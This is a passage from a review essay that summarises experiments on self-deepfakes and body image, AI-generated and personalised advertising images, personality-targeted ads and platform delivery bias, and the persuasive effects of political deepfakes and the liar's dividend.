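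### Seeing an improved version of oneself

Idealised pictures of other people can make viewers less satisfied with their own looks. When the idealised person has the viewer's own face, one prediction is that she will feel worse because she compares herself with the improved version. The opposite prediction is that she will feel better because she takes the picture as a sign of how good she could look.

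In *I Found a More Attractive Deepfaked Self*, Wu, Ma and Zhang (2021) tested how deepfakes of oneself affect body image, using ZAO, a Chinese app that puts a user's face on a celebrity in a video. They randomly assigned 128 women aged 18 to 31 to watch ten videos of celebrities with either the participant's own face or the celebrity's. Women who saw their own face rated themselves as more attractive and were more satisfied with their facial features than women who saw the celebrity's. The two groups did not differ in satisfaction with their body shape, even though the first group had seen their face on a celebrity's body.

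*If I Were the Attractive Celebrity*, a conference abstract on the experiment, reports an effect on overall body satisfaction equivalent to a d of about 0.6. Part of this difference between the groups arose because satisfaction fell among women who watched the ordinary celebrity videos. The evidence for that fall (p = 0.002) is stronger than for a rise among women who saw themselves in the deepfakes (p = 0.041). No group watched something unrelated to beauty, so it is hard to tell how much the deepfakes helped and how much they only spared women an unflattering comparison.

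Because these videos were personalised, the experiment is more relevant to tailored advertising than most. The videos resemble Campbell's idea of advertisements that show the viewer wearing the clothes. The experiment is less relevant to self-morphs, because the benefit seemed to come from women imagining a more attractive version of themselves, and a viewer who doesn't recognise her own features has no reason to do that. The women were also not being sold anything, whereas an advertiser might prefer to show a viewer a flattering picture and then remind her that she doesn't look like that yet.

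In a separate experiment with 205 female students in China, seeing a selfie with digital make-up improved the students' mood and how they rated their appearance. It did not improve their implicit self-esteem, which researchers measure indirectly rather than by asking. The students may have enjoyed the picture without changing their deeper view of themselves.

Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026) are more worried. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, their systematic review, draws on self-discrepancy theory, which holds that people suffer when they see a gap between who they are and who they would like to be. A filtered selfie may widen that gap more than a celebrity's photograph does, because the selfie looks attainable. The review links idealised self-images to anxiety about appearance, and suggests that avatars that resemble users without idealising them may be harmless or even protective.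 But its search returned 624 records and only eight eligible studies. None of these measured whether people appreciated their bodies, so they were better able to detect harm than benefit.

The disagreement may partly reflect when the effects are measured. A woman may feel better just after seeing herself as a film star but worse when she looks in the mirror the next morning, and the experiment with celebrity videos measured only the immediate effect. Long-term use is harder to study by experiment, so researchers often rely on surveys, which make it difficult to separate cause from effect. According to *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem*, some studies find that people who edit their photographs more are less satisfied with their bodies, while others find no link. Where a link exists, dissatisfaction may lead to editing rather than the reverse.

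*Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* followed people over time and found that anxiety about appearance and the use of beauty filters each predicted the other. The two may reinforce each other, but something else, such as critical friends, could cause both. Users in the study chose their own filters, whereas an advertising platform would choose which users see idealised pictures of themselves. If anxious people clicked on such pictures more often, delivery optimisation would tend to show them more of these pictures, whether or not the pictures had caused the anxiety.

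## Trials of tailored and AI-generated advertising images

Reports of advertising trials often combine two questions: whether AI-made pictures sell better than pictures made by people, and whether tailoring a picture to the viewer helps. These questions are separate, because an AI-made picture can be the same for everyone and a tailored picture can be an ordinary photograph. If a company replaces one photograph with a thousand tailored AI-made variants and sales rise, it can't tell from the rise which change helped.

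### AI-made pictures and human-made ones

Advertisers choose when to use AI, and the campaigns in which they use it may differ from the rest in other ways. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing "sibling" advertisements on Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News. In July 2023 Taboola launched a free tool that generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers found 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers that belonged to sibling groups, in which one advertiser had created advertisements on the same day for the same campaign and product, some with AI-generated pictures and others with human-made ones. Advertisers tend to run successful advertisements for longer, so the researchers stopped counting clicks for a whole group as soon as any advertisement in it stopped running.

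Across all these groups, AI-generated pictures had a click-through rate of 0.76% and human-made ones 0.65%. But when the researchers compared siblings only with each other, the odds of a click were about 7% lower for AI-generated pictures, with a 95% interval from 19% lower to 6% higher. This comparison gives no sign that AI increased clicks on average, and it may have slightly reduced them.

Exner and colleagues suspected that this average hid a difference between convincing and unconvincing pictures. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to rate all 1,751 pictures on a five-step scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated", with five people rating each picture. Let *L* be a picture's score on this scale, from 0 to 1. When an AI-generated picture replaces a human-made one that looks equally artificial, the fitted model gives

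change in the log-odds of a click = 0.287 − 0.518 × *L*

Because clicks are rare, this converts almost directly into a change in the click-through rate.

| How the picture looks | *L* | Click-through rate of AI-generated pictures, compared with human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | 0 | 33% higher |
| Likely human-made | 0.25 | 17% higher |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 3% higher |
| Likely AI-generated | 0.75 | 10% lower |
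| Definitely AI-generated | 1 | 21% lower |

The top and bottom rows are the least certain, since few of the AI-generated pictures scored close to either end of the scale.

Exner and colleagues interpret this as aversion to AI. Taboola did not tell viewers which pictures were AI-generated, so any aversion must have come from the pictures themselves. But human-made pictures that looked AI-generated also had a lower click-through rate (0.55%) than other human-made pictures (0.67%). Raters tended to classify strongly coloured pictures as AI-generated, and some viewers may simply dislike such pictures, whoever made them. The researchers adjusted for colour, sharpness and many other features, but they did not randomly vary how artificial the pictures looked.

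Faces seem to have helped the AI-generated pictures pass as human-made. Raters were more likely to think a picture was human-made if it contained a face, and the tool produced large faces somewhat more often than human designers did, though this difference was not quite significant. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI-generated pictures, while those who buy clicks to send people to pages full of more profitable advertisements did better with human-made ones.

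Stable Diffusion 2 is long outdated. When the researchers recreated 48 of the pictures with two models from 2024, raters found the new versions less artificial, but the average rating was still close to "not sure". Image generators have improved a lot since then, so more of their pictures probably now belong in the upper rows of the table. It is less clear whether those rows still describe how people respond, because viewers have also seen many more AI-generated pictures.

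### AI that creates and AI that edits

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose found a clearer advantage for AI. According to Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), they compared human experts' advertisements, AI-modified versions of them, and advertisements AI created from scratch. The AI-created ones got up to 19% more clicks, while the modified ones did no better than the originals. The advantage grew when AI also designed the product's packaging. Dataiads, a marketing-technology vendor, gives the click-through rates as 4.44% for AI-created advertisements and 3.73% for the experts' in a test with 105,999 showings, a gain of about seven clicks per thousand showings.

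The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Exner and colleagues argue that either the human-made or the AI-made advertisement can do better in any one pair, because both people and AI produce good and bad work. Material reproduced in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* shows one human-made shampoo advertisement beside five modified versions and four AI-created ones. If the human designer's work was weaker than usual, the AI-created pictures would look better than they are, and showing the same advertisements more often would not correct this. The Taboola data cover far more designers and products, so they are a better guide to what happens on average. Lee's team shows what AI can achieve when researchers use it carefully.

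The failure of the modified advertisements matters more for tailoring. According to The Decoder, the modifications included new backgrounds and faces, and people found the results less realistic, which made them less willing to buy. Swapping the face in a finished advertisement is the most obvious cheap way to tailor it, but this kind of editing brought no benefit in these tests, which did not try to match the face to the viewer. Newer models edit pictures more precisely, so the drawback may now be smaller.

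Advertisers could also train an image generator to produce pictures that people respond to. The University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) reports that image AI trained for goals such as attention or buying interest often outperforms traditional advertising. A large platform would be well placed to train such a generator because it records which pictures people click on.

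### The cost of admitting to AI

Lee's team also tested advertisements that disclosed the use of AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that disclosure decreased click-through rate by 31.5%. The abstract says "up to 31.5%", which suggests this was the largest of several estimates.

The Decoder reports that the 31.5% drop comes from comparing labelled AI-made advertisements with unlabelled human-made ones, not with the same AI-made advertisements without a label, so it may not reflect the label's effect alone. If human-made advertisements have a click-through rate of 3.73%, as in the test above, a rate 31.5% lower is about 2.6%. If the labelled advertisements were otherwise as good as the AI-created ones, which had a rate of 4.44% without a label, the label reduced clicks by about 42%. If they were more like the modified ones, the label's effect was closer to 31.5%.

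People also rated identical pictures lower when they knew that AI had made them, so an advertiser who has to disclose AI use could lose more than AI-created pictures had gained. This was one team's experiment, and labels worded or placed differently may have different effects.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found a smaller negative effect when people recognised AI-made advertisements for themselves. They asked 800 people to choose between human-made and AI-made advertisements that used general appeals, such as authority or scarcity. Participants chose the AI-made ones 59.1% of the time. Recognising them as AI-made reduced people's preference by 21.2 percentage points, but 29.4% of participants chose an AI-made advertisement despite knowing its origin.

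In their other experiment, 400 people compared advertisements tailored to their personality and chose the AI advertisements 51.1% of the time, which is consistent with no difference. This doesn't establish that tailoring removed AI's advantage, because the tailored advertisements contained only text, while the others combined text with pictures. Both experiments also compared AI with human work, not tailored advertisements with untailored ones, so they cannot show whether tailoring helps.

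### Tailored videos for 21,000 customers

The best-known trial of AI-made tailored advertising took place in India. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, worked with a company that sells environmentally friendly products directly to consumers. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes how they randomly divided 21,328 existing customers into three groups and sent each group a different kind of advertisement on WhatsApp:

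- a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador spoke to the customer, using a script based on the customer's purchase history
- a picture with text, also based on purchase history, which was the usual practice for this kind of marketing
- a video that was the same for everyone.

The ambassador took part in making the deepfake by recording 10 to 15 minutes of footage. Software then matched the deepfake's speech and facial movements to each new script. In one version, it greeted by name a customer who had bought dishwashing liquid and asked whether she had seen the company's new cleaning sheets. The marketing team wrote the messages, and AI only produced the videos.

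The tailored videos increased the click-through rate by 9.4 percentage points over the tailored pictures and by 6.5 percentage points over the generic videos. The research brief gives these units, and Kapoor and Kumar's abstract confirms them with "six to nine percentage points", but Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, writes that the rates were 9.4% and 6.5% higher. If 10% of customers clicked on the generic video, a gain of 6.5 percentage points would raise this to 16.5%, but a gain of 6.5% would raise it only to 10.65%.

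Chance probably doesn't explain gains of this size. If the three groups were about equal, each had about 7,100 customers, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.6 percentage points between two of them. The company also assigned customers at random and sent them the messages directly, so no auction influenced who received which version.

It is harder to say what caused the gains. The two figures imply that generic videos beat tailored pictures by 2.9 points, so the format mattered. A fourth group with generic pictures would have shown how much tailoring helped when the format was a picture. The comparison between the two kinds of video is more informative, but they differed in more than their use of purchase history. The tailored videos addressed customers by name, and a person the customers may have recognised seemed to be talking to each of them individually. Few customers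 can have received such a message before, and each received it only once. Kapoor and Kumar acknowledge that the novelty may wear off. One way to separate these influences would be to send some customers a video that greets them by name but recommends a random product.

The trial shows that tailored words from a synthetic speaker can attract clicks. It did not test the effect of tailoring the face, because all customers who received a tailored video saw the same ambassador.

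Cost may matter to advertisers as much as the gain in clicks. The researchers roughly estimate that hiring a celebrity and building a high-quality digital copy costs about $120,000, after which each video costs about $1. The average is then $13 a video for 10,000 customers and $2.20 for 100,000, compared with about $120 for each video the celebrity records in person. At these prices, tailoring could be worthwhile even if the gain were much smaller than in India.

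### How much tailoring, and of what kind

In *The Inverted U-Shaped Effect of Personalization on Consumer Attitudes* (Advertising Research Foundation, 2025), Xie, Sun and Sun varied the degree of tailoring in AI-generated advertisements for travel, sports drinks and smart speakers. They report that people responded best to moderate personalisation in all three experiments. They attribute this to a balance between how useful and how threatening an advertisement seems. High personalisation made people feel more threatened and reduced their trust, and the pattern was stronger among people who worry about privacy. The results support the theory that the benefits of tailoring rise and then fall, but the experiments measured what people thought of the advertisements, not what they bought.

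A review of earlier experiments gives less support to the second half of the curve. MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* summarises a meta-analysis by Tien Ee Dominic Yeo, Tsz Hang Chu and Qiqi Li, which pooled 114 results from 53 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Personalised advertisements led to somewhat better attitudes and somewhat stronger intentions to act than generic ones. People noticed when advertisements were intrusive, but this made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

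The two findings can both be true. If most of the 53 studies used slight or moderate tailoring, few participants would have seen the level at which Xie, Sun and Sun found that attitudes worsened. An average over many studies can also hide a pattern in which tailoring helps at low levels and hurts at high ones, because the gains and losses cancel out. But the meta-analysis counts against the idea that any sign of intrusion ruins an advertisement.

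Studies that personalised advertisements using people's real browsing or search histories found clearly stronger effects than those that asked people to imagine a personalised advertisement, which found no significant effect. Experiments based on imagined situations may therefore understate the effect of real tailoring. Tailoring also worked better when it drew on people's behaviour without making this obvious than when it mentioned their name or location. The videos in India greeted customers by name and still did well, perhaps because the company already knew its customers, or perhaps because of the novelty.

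Yeo, Chu and Li found that perceived relevance accounted for the whole effect of personalisation. But people who like an advertisement for other reasons may also call it relevant, which weakens this evidence. If the finding is right, it helps to explain the weak results for self-morphs, because a viewer who does not notice her own features in a stranger's face has no reason to find the advertisement more relevant.

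Personalisation had no persuasive advantage in political and charity advertisements. MediaCat suggests that people may be more alert to manipulation in those areas.

Few of these studies show which pictures suit which people. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, built a dataset to help answer that question. It contains 28,454 pictures, some generated with DALL·E and some from Google, each meant to encourage a behaviour such as giving up smoking or reading food labels. The pictures use nine strategies, such as showing the benefits of the behaviour, the harm from avoiding it, or how many other people do it. The researchers recruited 2,521 people in South Korea, who answered questionnaires about their personality and values and each rated up to 54 pictures, from 0 to 10, on how strongly the picture motivated them.

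AI models predicted these ratings better when they had the viewer's psychological characteristics as well as the picture. A small model trained on the data outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o overall. The researchers also built a generator that produces pictures to suit a given message and viewer's characteristics. They scored its pictures with their own prediction model, so the scores are evidence that the pictures match patterns in the ratings, but not that they persuade people. Even a high rating from a participant may not mean a change in behaviour, since someone who gives an anti-smoking picture 9 out of 10 may go on smoking. Only four people rated each picture, so it is hard to tell a real difference in taste from a careless answer, although patterns across thousands of pictures are more reliable.

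### Matching advertisements to personality

The most widely cited evidence on real behaviour comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Facebook "Likes" instead. They used an older database of millions of users' personality scores and Likes to find which Likes were typical of extraverts and which of introverts. For example, people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts, and people who liked the science-fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverts.

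In the first of three campaigns, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women. According to Entrepreneur, one advertisement for extraverts showed women enjoying a party, with a slogan about dancing. The researchers showed both sets of advertisements to both audiences. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases.

| Audience | Purchases per 100,000 people, matching advertisement | Purchases per 100,000 people, mismatched advertisement |
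|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |

Overall, people were 1.54 times as likely to buy after seeing a matching advertisement, which amounts to about five more purchases for every 100,000 people reached. The effect came mostly from introverts, and the difference among extraverts was small enough to be due to chance. Matching made no difference to clicks.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, the preference for novelty over convention. Matching advertisements got 38% more clicks and 31% more installations than mismatched ones. Most of the effect again came from one group, people low in openness: 0.96% installed the app after a matching advertisement and 0.41% after a mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after a matching advertisement (0.48% against 0.53%), a difference consistent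 with chance.

For the third campaign, the researchers rewrote the text of an advertisement for a puzzle game to suit its mostly introverted audience. The new text described the game as a way to relax after a hard day, instead of promising intense action as the old text had. It got 30% more clicks and 15% more installations than the old text. This campaign had only one audience, so the new text might have worked better on anyone, though Matz and colleagues present further analysis against that explanation.

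The paper's summary mentions up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The first figure comes from the crossword app and the second from the beauty retailer, whose matching advertisements got no extra clicks. The advertisements varied in wording as well as pictures, so the results don't show how much the pictures contributed.

### Why comparing two versions is not a randomised test

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that these designs could not establish cause and effect. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery optimisation determined which members of each audience saw each advertisement. If different advertisements reached different kinds of people within an audience, the results would reflect differences between those people as well as between the advertisements.

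Suppose a platform shows each of two equally effective pictures to 10,000 people. Regular online shoppers click on either picture 3% of the time, and everyone else 1% of the time. But early results lead the platform to show picture A mostly to regular shoppers and picture B mostly to other people.

| Picture | Regular shoppers reached | Other people reached | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
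| A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 240 + 20 = 260 | 2.6% |
| B | 2,000 | 8,000 | 60 + 80 = 140 | 1.4% |

Both pictures would have had a click rate of 2% if the platform had shown each to 5,000 people of each kind, yet picture A seems almost twice as good. A better picture can even have the lower click rate. If B increased everyone's chance of clicking by a tenth, to 3.3% and 1.1%, its rate would still be only about 1.5%. A larger trial would not help, because the mixture of people would be just as uneven.

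In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that optimisation can threaten the validity of such studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their results. Their main finding makes the objection harder to sustain than in the example. If Facebook had only found keener buyers for the party advertisements, those advertisements would have done better with both audiences. To produce the same pattern as matching, it would have had to find keener buyers for them among extraverts and less keen ones among introverts. This could happen if, for instance, the party advertisements went mainly to younger women, and young women in the two audiences had different shopping habits. The effect remained when the original analysis allowed for age, but Facebook's software could have responded to many other things.

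The crossword campaign is more concerning because its advertisements were delivered very unevenly. Facebook showed the advertisement for people high in openness to 29,277 people in the matching audience and only 8,926 in the mismatched one. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, though the unequal numbers don't prove it. The matching effect is plausible, and the beauty campaign is decent evidence for it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

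Researchers have measured how common "divergent delivery" is, where a platform shows the advertisements being compared in a test to different kinds of people. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) gives the example of a landscaping company that tests one advertisement about sustainability and another about beauty. The platform may show the first to people who enjoy the outdoors and the second to people interested in home decoration. The company then can't tell whether the winning advertisement had a better message or was shown to a more receptive audience.

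In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests, which advertisers run on Meta's platforms to compare versions of an advertisement. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. They compared the people who saw each version on 86 characteristics, 72 of which come from the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank advertisements. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

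The researchers found almost no such differences in 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare an advertisement with no advertisement. Only 0.16% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In a Lift test, Meta randomly puts some people in a control group and runs the auction for them as usual, but if the advertisement wins, Meta withholds it and shows the runner-up. The same software selects both groups in the same way, so the test gives a sound estimate of the advertisement's effect on the people it reached. Two Lift tests of different pictures could still reach different people.

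Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is not a fault, because advertisers want to know how a version will perform with the audience the platform finds for it. Braun and Schwartz accept this for advertisers who will run the same campaign on the same platform. They advise against using the results to learn how people in general respond to a picture, as a psychologist studying whether tailoring persuades would want to do.

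An advertiser can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same objective, audience, budget and bidding method, and by choosing where they appear instead of letting Meta decide. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests that met all these conditions, but only three of the 181,890 tests did. A search through two years of tests found 17 more.

The objection also applies to some trials of AI-made pictures. Exner and colleagues accept that their results combine the effects of a picture and its delivery. They consider this less serious on Taboola, which has less information about its viewers than Meta does, and they found similar results in the first few days of a campaign, before the software had learned much. Lee's team ran their field test on Google's advertising network, where software also helps decide who sees each ad, so some of the 19% gain or the loss from disclosure may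 reflect different audiences. The Indian trial avoided the problem by sending its messages directly.

Another solution is to show people the advertisements in an experiment outside the platform. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) took political advertisements from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how well each would appeal to people with different levels of openness. In a pilot study, each of the 565 participants saw five advertisements that matched their personality and five that did not, so no delivery system could give the two kinds different audiences. As the title indicates, the matched advertisements kept an advantage even when a warning came first. This appears to conflict with the meta-analysis, which found no benefit from personalisation in politics. The benefit may depend on whether advertisers tailor to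 personality or to name, location or browsing history.

### What clicks leave out

Clicks are a poor guide to purchases. Matz and colleagues' beauty advertisements led to more purchases when they matched the viewer's personality, but got no more clicks. Convincing AI-generated pictures on Taboola got more clicks, but Exner and colleagues found no significant change in the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other desired action. Their estimate for advertisements aimed at purchases is imprecise, ranging from a fall of about 5% in the odds that a click led to such an action to a rise of about 46%.

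Even purchase counts can mislead, because some buyers would have bought the product without seeing an advertisement. Suppose 20 people buy the product after seeing a tailored advertisement and 15 buy it after seeing a plain one. If the platform showed the tailored one to likely buyers, 18 of those 20 might have bought the product anyway, compared with 10 of the 15. The tailored advertisement would then have caused two purchases and the plain one five. An A/B test has no group that sees neither advertisement, so it cannot show how many people would have bought the product anyway.

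Click data also provide very little information about people who don't click. On Taboola, more than 99% of showings led to no click. If a tailored picture attracted two extra people in a thousand but unsettled fifty others, it would count as a success when judged by clicks. The discomfort that some theories predict would mostly occur among those fifty. They might trust the brand less or avoid the website, but an advertiser would have to survey them to find out.

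The trials described above report clicks, installations, purchases and opinions of advertisements. These measures cannot distinguish a tailored picture that helped someone find a useful product from one that led her to make a bad purchase. A customer may later return the product, cancel the subscription or wish she had never seen the offer, while the platform still counts her click as a success. Researchers could measure some of this regret with return rates, complaints and interviews a few weeks after the purchase.

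The same gap makes it hard to judge harm. Matz and colleagues tested consumer products because these raise few ethical problems, but they warn that someone could use the method to show casino advertisements to people with traits linked to problem gambling. A system that optimises for clicks or deposits would favour showing advertisements to compulsive gamblers. Even a small effect could matter. About five extra purchases per 100,000 people would do negligible harm if the product were face cream, but a casino that reached three million people with the same success would gain about 160 gamblers, whom the matching would have selected for their vulnerability.

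## Experiments on political deepfakes aimed at chosen audiences

Someone who wants to damage a politician could show a fake only to the voters it would upset most. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) appears to be the first study to test this. The researchers used about 25 hours of footage to make a deepfake of a leading politician from the CDA, a centre-right Christian Democratic party in the Netherlands. In a five-second television clip, he seemed to say, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it."

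The 278 participants were about half Christian and half non-religious. Within each group, participants saw either the deepfake or the original clip, assigned at random. The Christians represented a targeted audience because the joke seemed more likely to offend them. Everyone assigned to the deepfake saw the same one, so the experiment tested the effect of choosing an audience, not of tailoring a video to each viewer.

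| Group | People who saw deepfake / original | Rating of politician after deepfake (1–7) | Rating after original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 144 / 133 | 4.31 | 4.62 |
| Non-religious | 73 / 67 | 4.15 | 4.62 |
| Christians | 72 / 66 | about 4.5 | about 4.6 |
| Past CDA voters | 36 / 24 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| Past CDA voters who pray at least weekly | 14 / 10 | 4.72 | 5.43 |

In the whole sample, the deepfake lowered opinions of the politician (d of about 0.3). The party's rating fell from 4.76 to 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Targeting Christians did not help, since the deepfake hardly changed their opinions and did more damage among the non-religious people it was not meant for. Tailoring seemed to matter only for very religious CDA voters, whose rating of the party also fell, from 7.30 to 6.07. Because the researchers recruited extra Christians,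 these voters made up 9% of the sample but would be roughly 5% of the Dutch public.

Even this narrow result is weak. The reported p-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for differences in the expected direction. With the usual two-sided test, the fall in the politician's rating among these 24 people has a p-value of about 0.08. Showing that targeting amplifies a deepfake also requires a larger fall in this group than among everyone else. The published averages imply a fall of 0.71 points in the narrow group and 0.29 among other participants. The gap of 0.42 points has a standard error of about 0.41, so it is consistent with no amplification. An experiment would need about 180 people in each of the four groups being compared to detect a gap of that size four times out of five. The two groups that matter most had 14 and 10.

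The averages also imply that the remaining CDA voters rated the politician about 0.4 points higher after the deepfake. Dobber and colleagues suggest that party loyalty led these voters to find reasons to excuse him. That might explain why their opinion of him did not fall, but it hardly explains a rise, and chance is a simpler explanation for both changes. The researchers conclude that people should worry more about deepfakes in general than about microtargeted ones.

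### Whether the moving face adds anything

A deepfake can do harm even if it is no worse than an ordinary lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger compared the two in the autumn of 2020 for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and showed it to participants in an imitation Facebook feed as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text story or an actor's impersonation. Other participants saw an attack advertisement or no fake at all.

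The video deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. With 5,724 participants, the study would probably have detected an advantage for video of more than about five percentage points. The video made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the text and audio did, but the difference was not significant, and the video was not significantly more damaging than the attack advertisement.

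More recent experiments have mostly had similar results. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes Irish research in which deepfakes made by students reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians shown, but were not consistently more effective than text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text, AI-generated still pictures or real videos presented in a false context. Video was more credible on only one of two topics, the war in Ukraine. In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations, an AI-generated video did not provoke the strongest emotions, although the researchers had expected it to.

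However, in an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos of a scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with simple editing were as harmful as deepfakes, so any advantage video has may not depend on AI.

A more outrageous deepfake should offend its target audience more, but fewer people will believe it. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to tell deepfakes from real clips. Only 21% recognised a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about taxes, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

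### Damage without belief

A fake that fails to convince people can still do harm. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The first contained a genuine clip. The second added a false caption to that clip, saying that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The third was a "cheapfake", which used ordinary editing to splice in her words from other interviews, and the fourth was a deepfake in which a voice imitator made the claim while posing as her. All ratings are on seven-point scales.

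| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper gives 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its own intervals and overall average imply 2.73.)

The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the genuine clip, and thought less of von der Leyen. Both effects were about d = 0.3. Average belief rose only to the midpoint of the scale, so the typical viewer went from mild disagreement to indecision. The cheapfake increased belief in the false claim at least as much. No group read the claim without a video, so the experiment can't show how much von der Leyen's face contributed.

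In a study of political deepfakes, Michael Hameleers, Dobber and colleagues followed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Most viewers doubted the videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

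The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician. Opponents had little room to lower their ratings. This supports choosing an audience more strongly than Dobber and colleagues' result does, and it suggests that an attacker should target the politician's own supporters. But it conflicts with the finding by Dobber and colleagues that CDA voters as a whole barely reacted. The content may explain the difference, because a supporter can forgive a tasteless joke more easily than a speech that contradicts what the politician stands for.

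### Uncertainty and trust in news

Deepfakes could also make people doubt news that is true. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested this with a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump. Some participants saw deceptively shortened versions, and others saw the full video, which goes on to explain the trick. They report in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* that the shortened versions were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had said the words, but left more of them unsure.

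The researchers also found that this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. This link is weaker evidence of a causal effect than the rise in uncertainty, because they randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty. People who already distrusted online news may have been more willing to say that they weren't sure.

Learning that one has been fooled may matter more than seeing the fake. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) told some of their 951 German participants that what they had just seen or heard was a deepfake. These people then found media less credible, whether the fake had been audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants who had received genuine material did not find media less credible, though the experiment affected even their confidence in telling real from fake. Warnings and corrections might therefore reduce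 trust in media themselves, but a drop measured just after an unpleasant surprise may not last.

Political loyalty also affects which real videos people reject. Barari and colleagues included a real recording of Obama hinting to the Russian president about what he could do after re-election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Participants knew they were looking for fakes, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be at home.

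### Calling real footage fake

A politician caught on camera can take advantage of doubts about whether videos are real by claiming that the footage is a deepfake. The law professors Chesney and Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that measured it with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real politician's embarrassing remarks and then read either a made-up response from the politician or none. One kind of response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

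When participants had read about the remarks, both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, they cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. When participants had watched the remarks on video, the claims increased support in only one of four tests, by 0.14 standard deviations. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

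The false claims of misinformation worked better than an apology, but only about as well as a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes existed, so the technology may have added little to the liar's dividend, at least for written reports.

The one success against video came in November 2022, after a failure in February 2021. Over that period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Schiff and colleagues mention growing awareness as a possible reason for the later success, but that test also took place just after an election, when partisan feelings may have been stronger.

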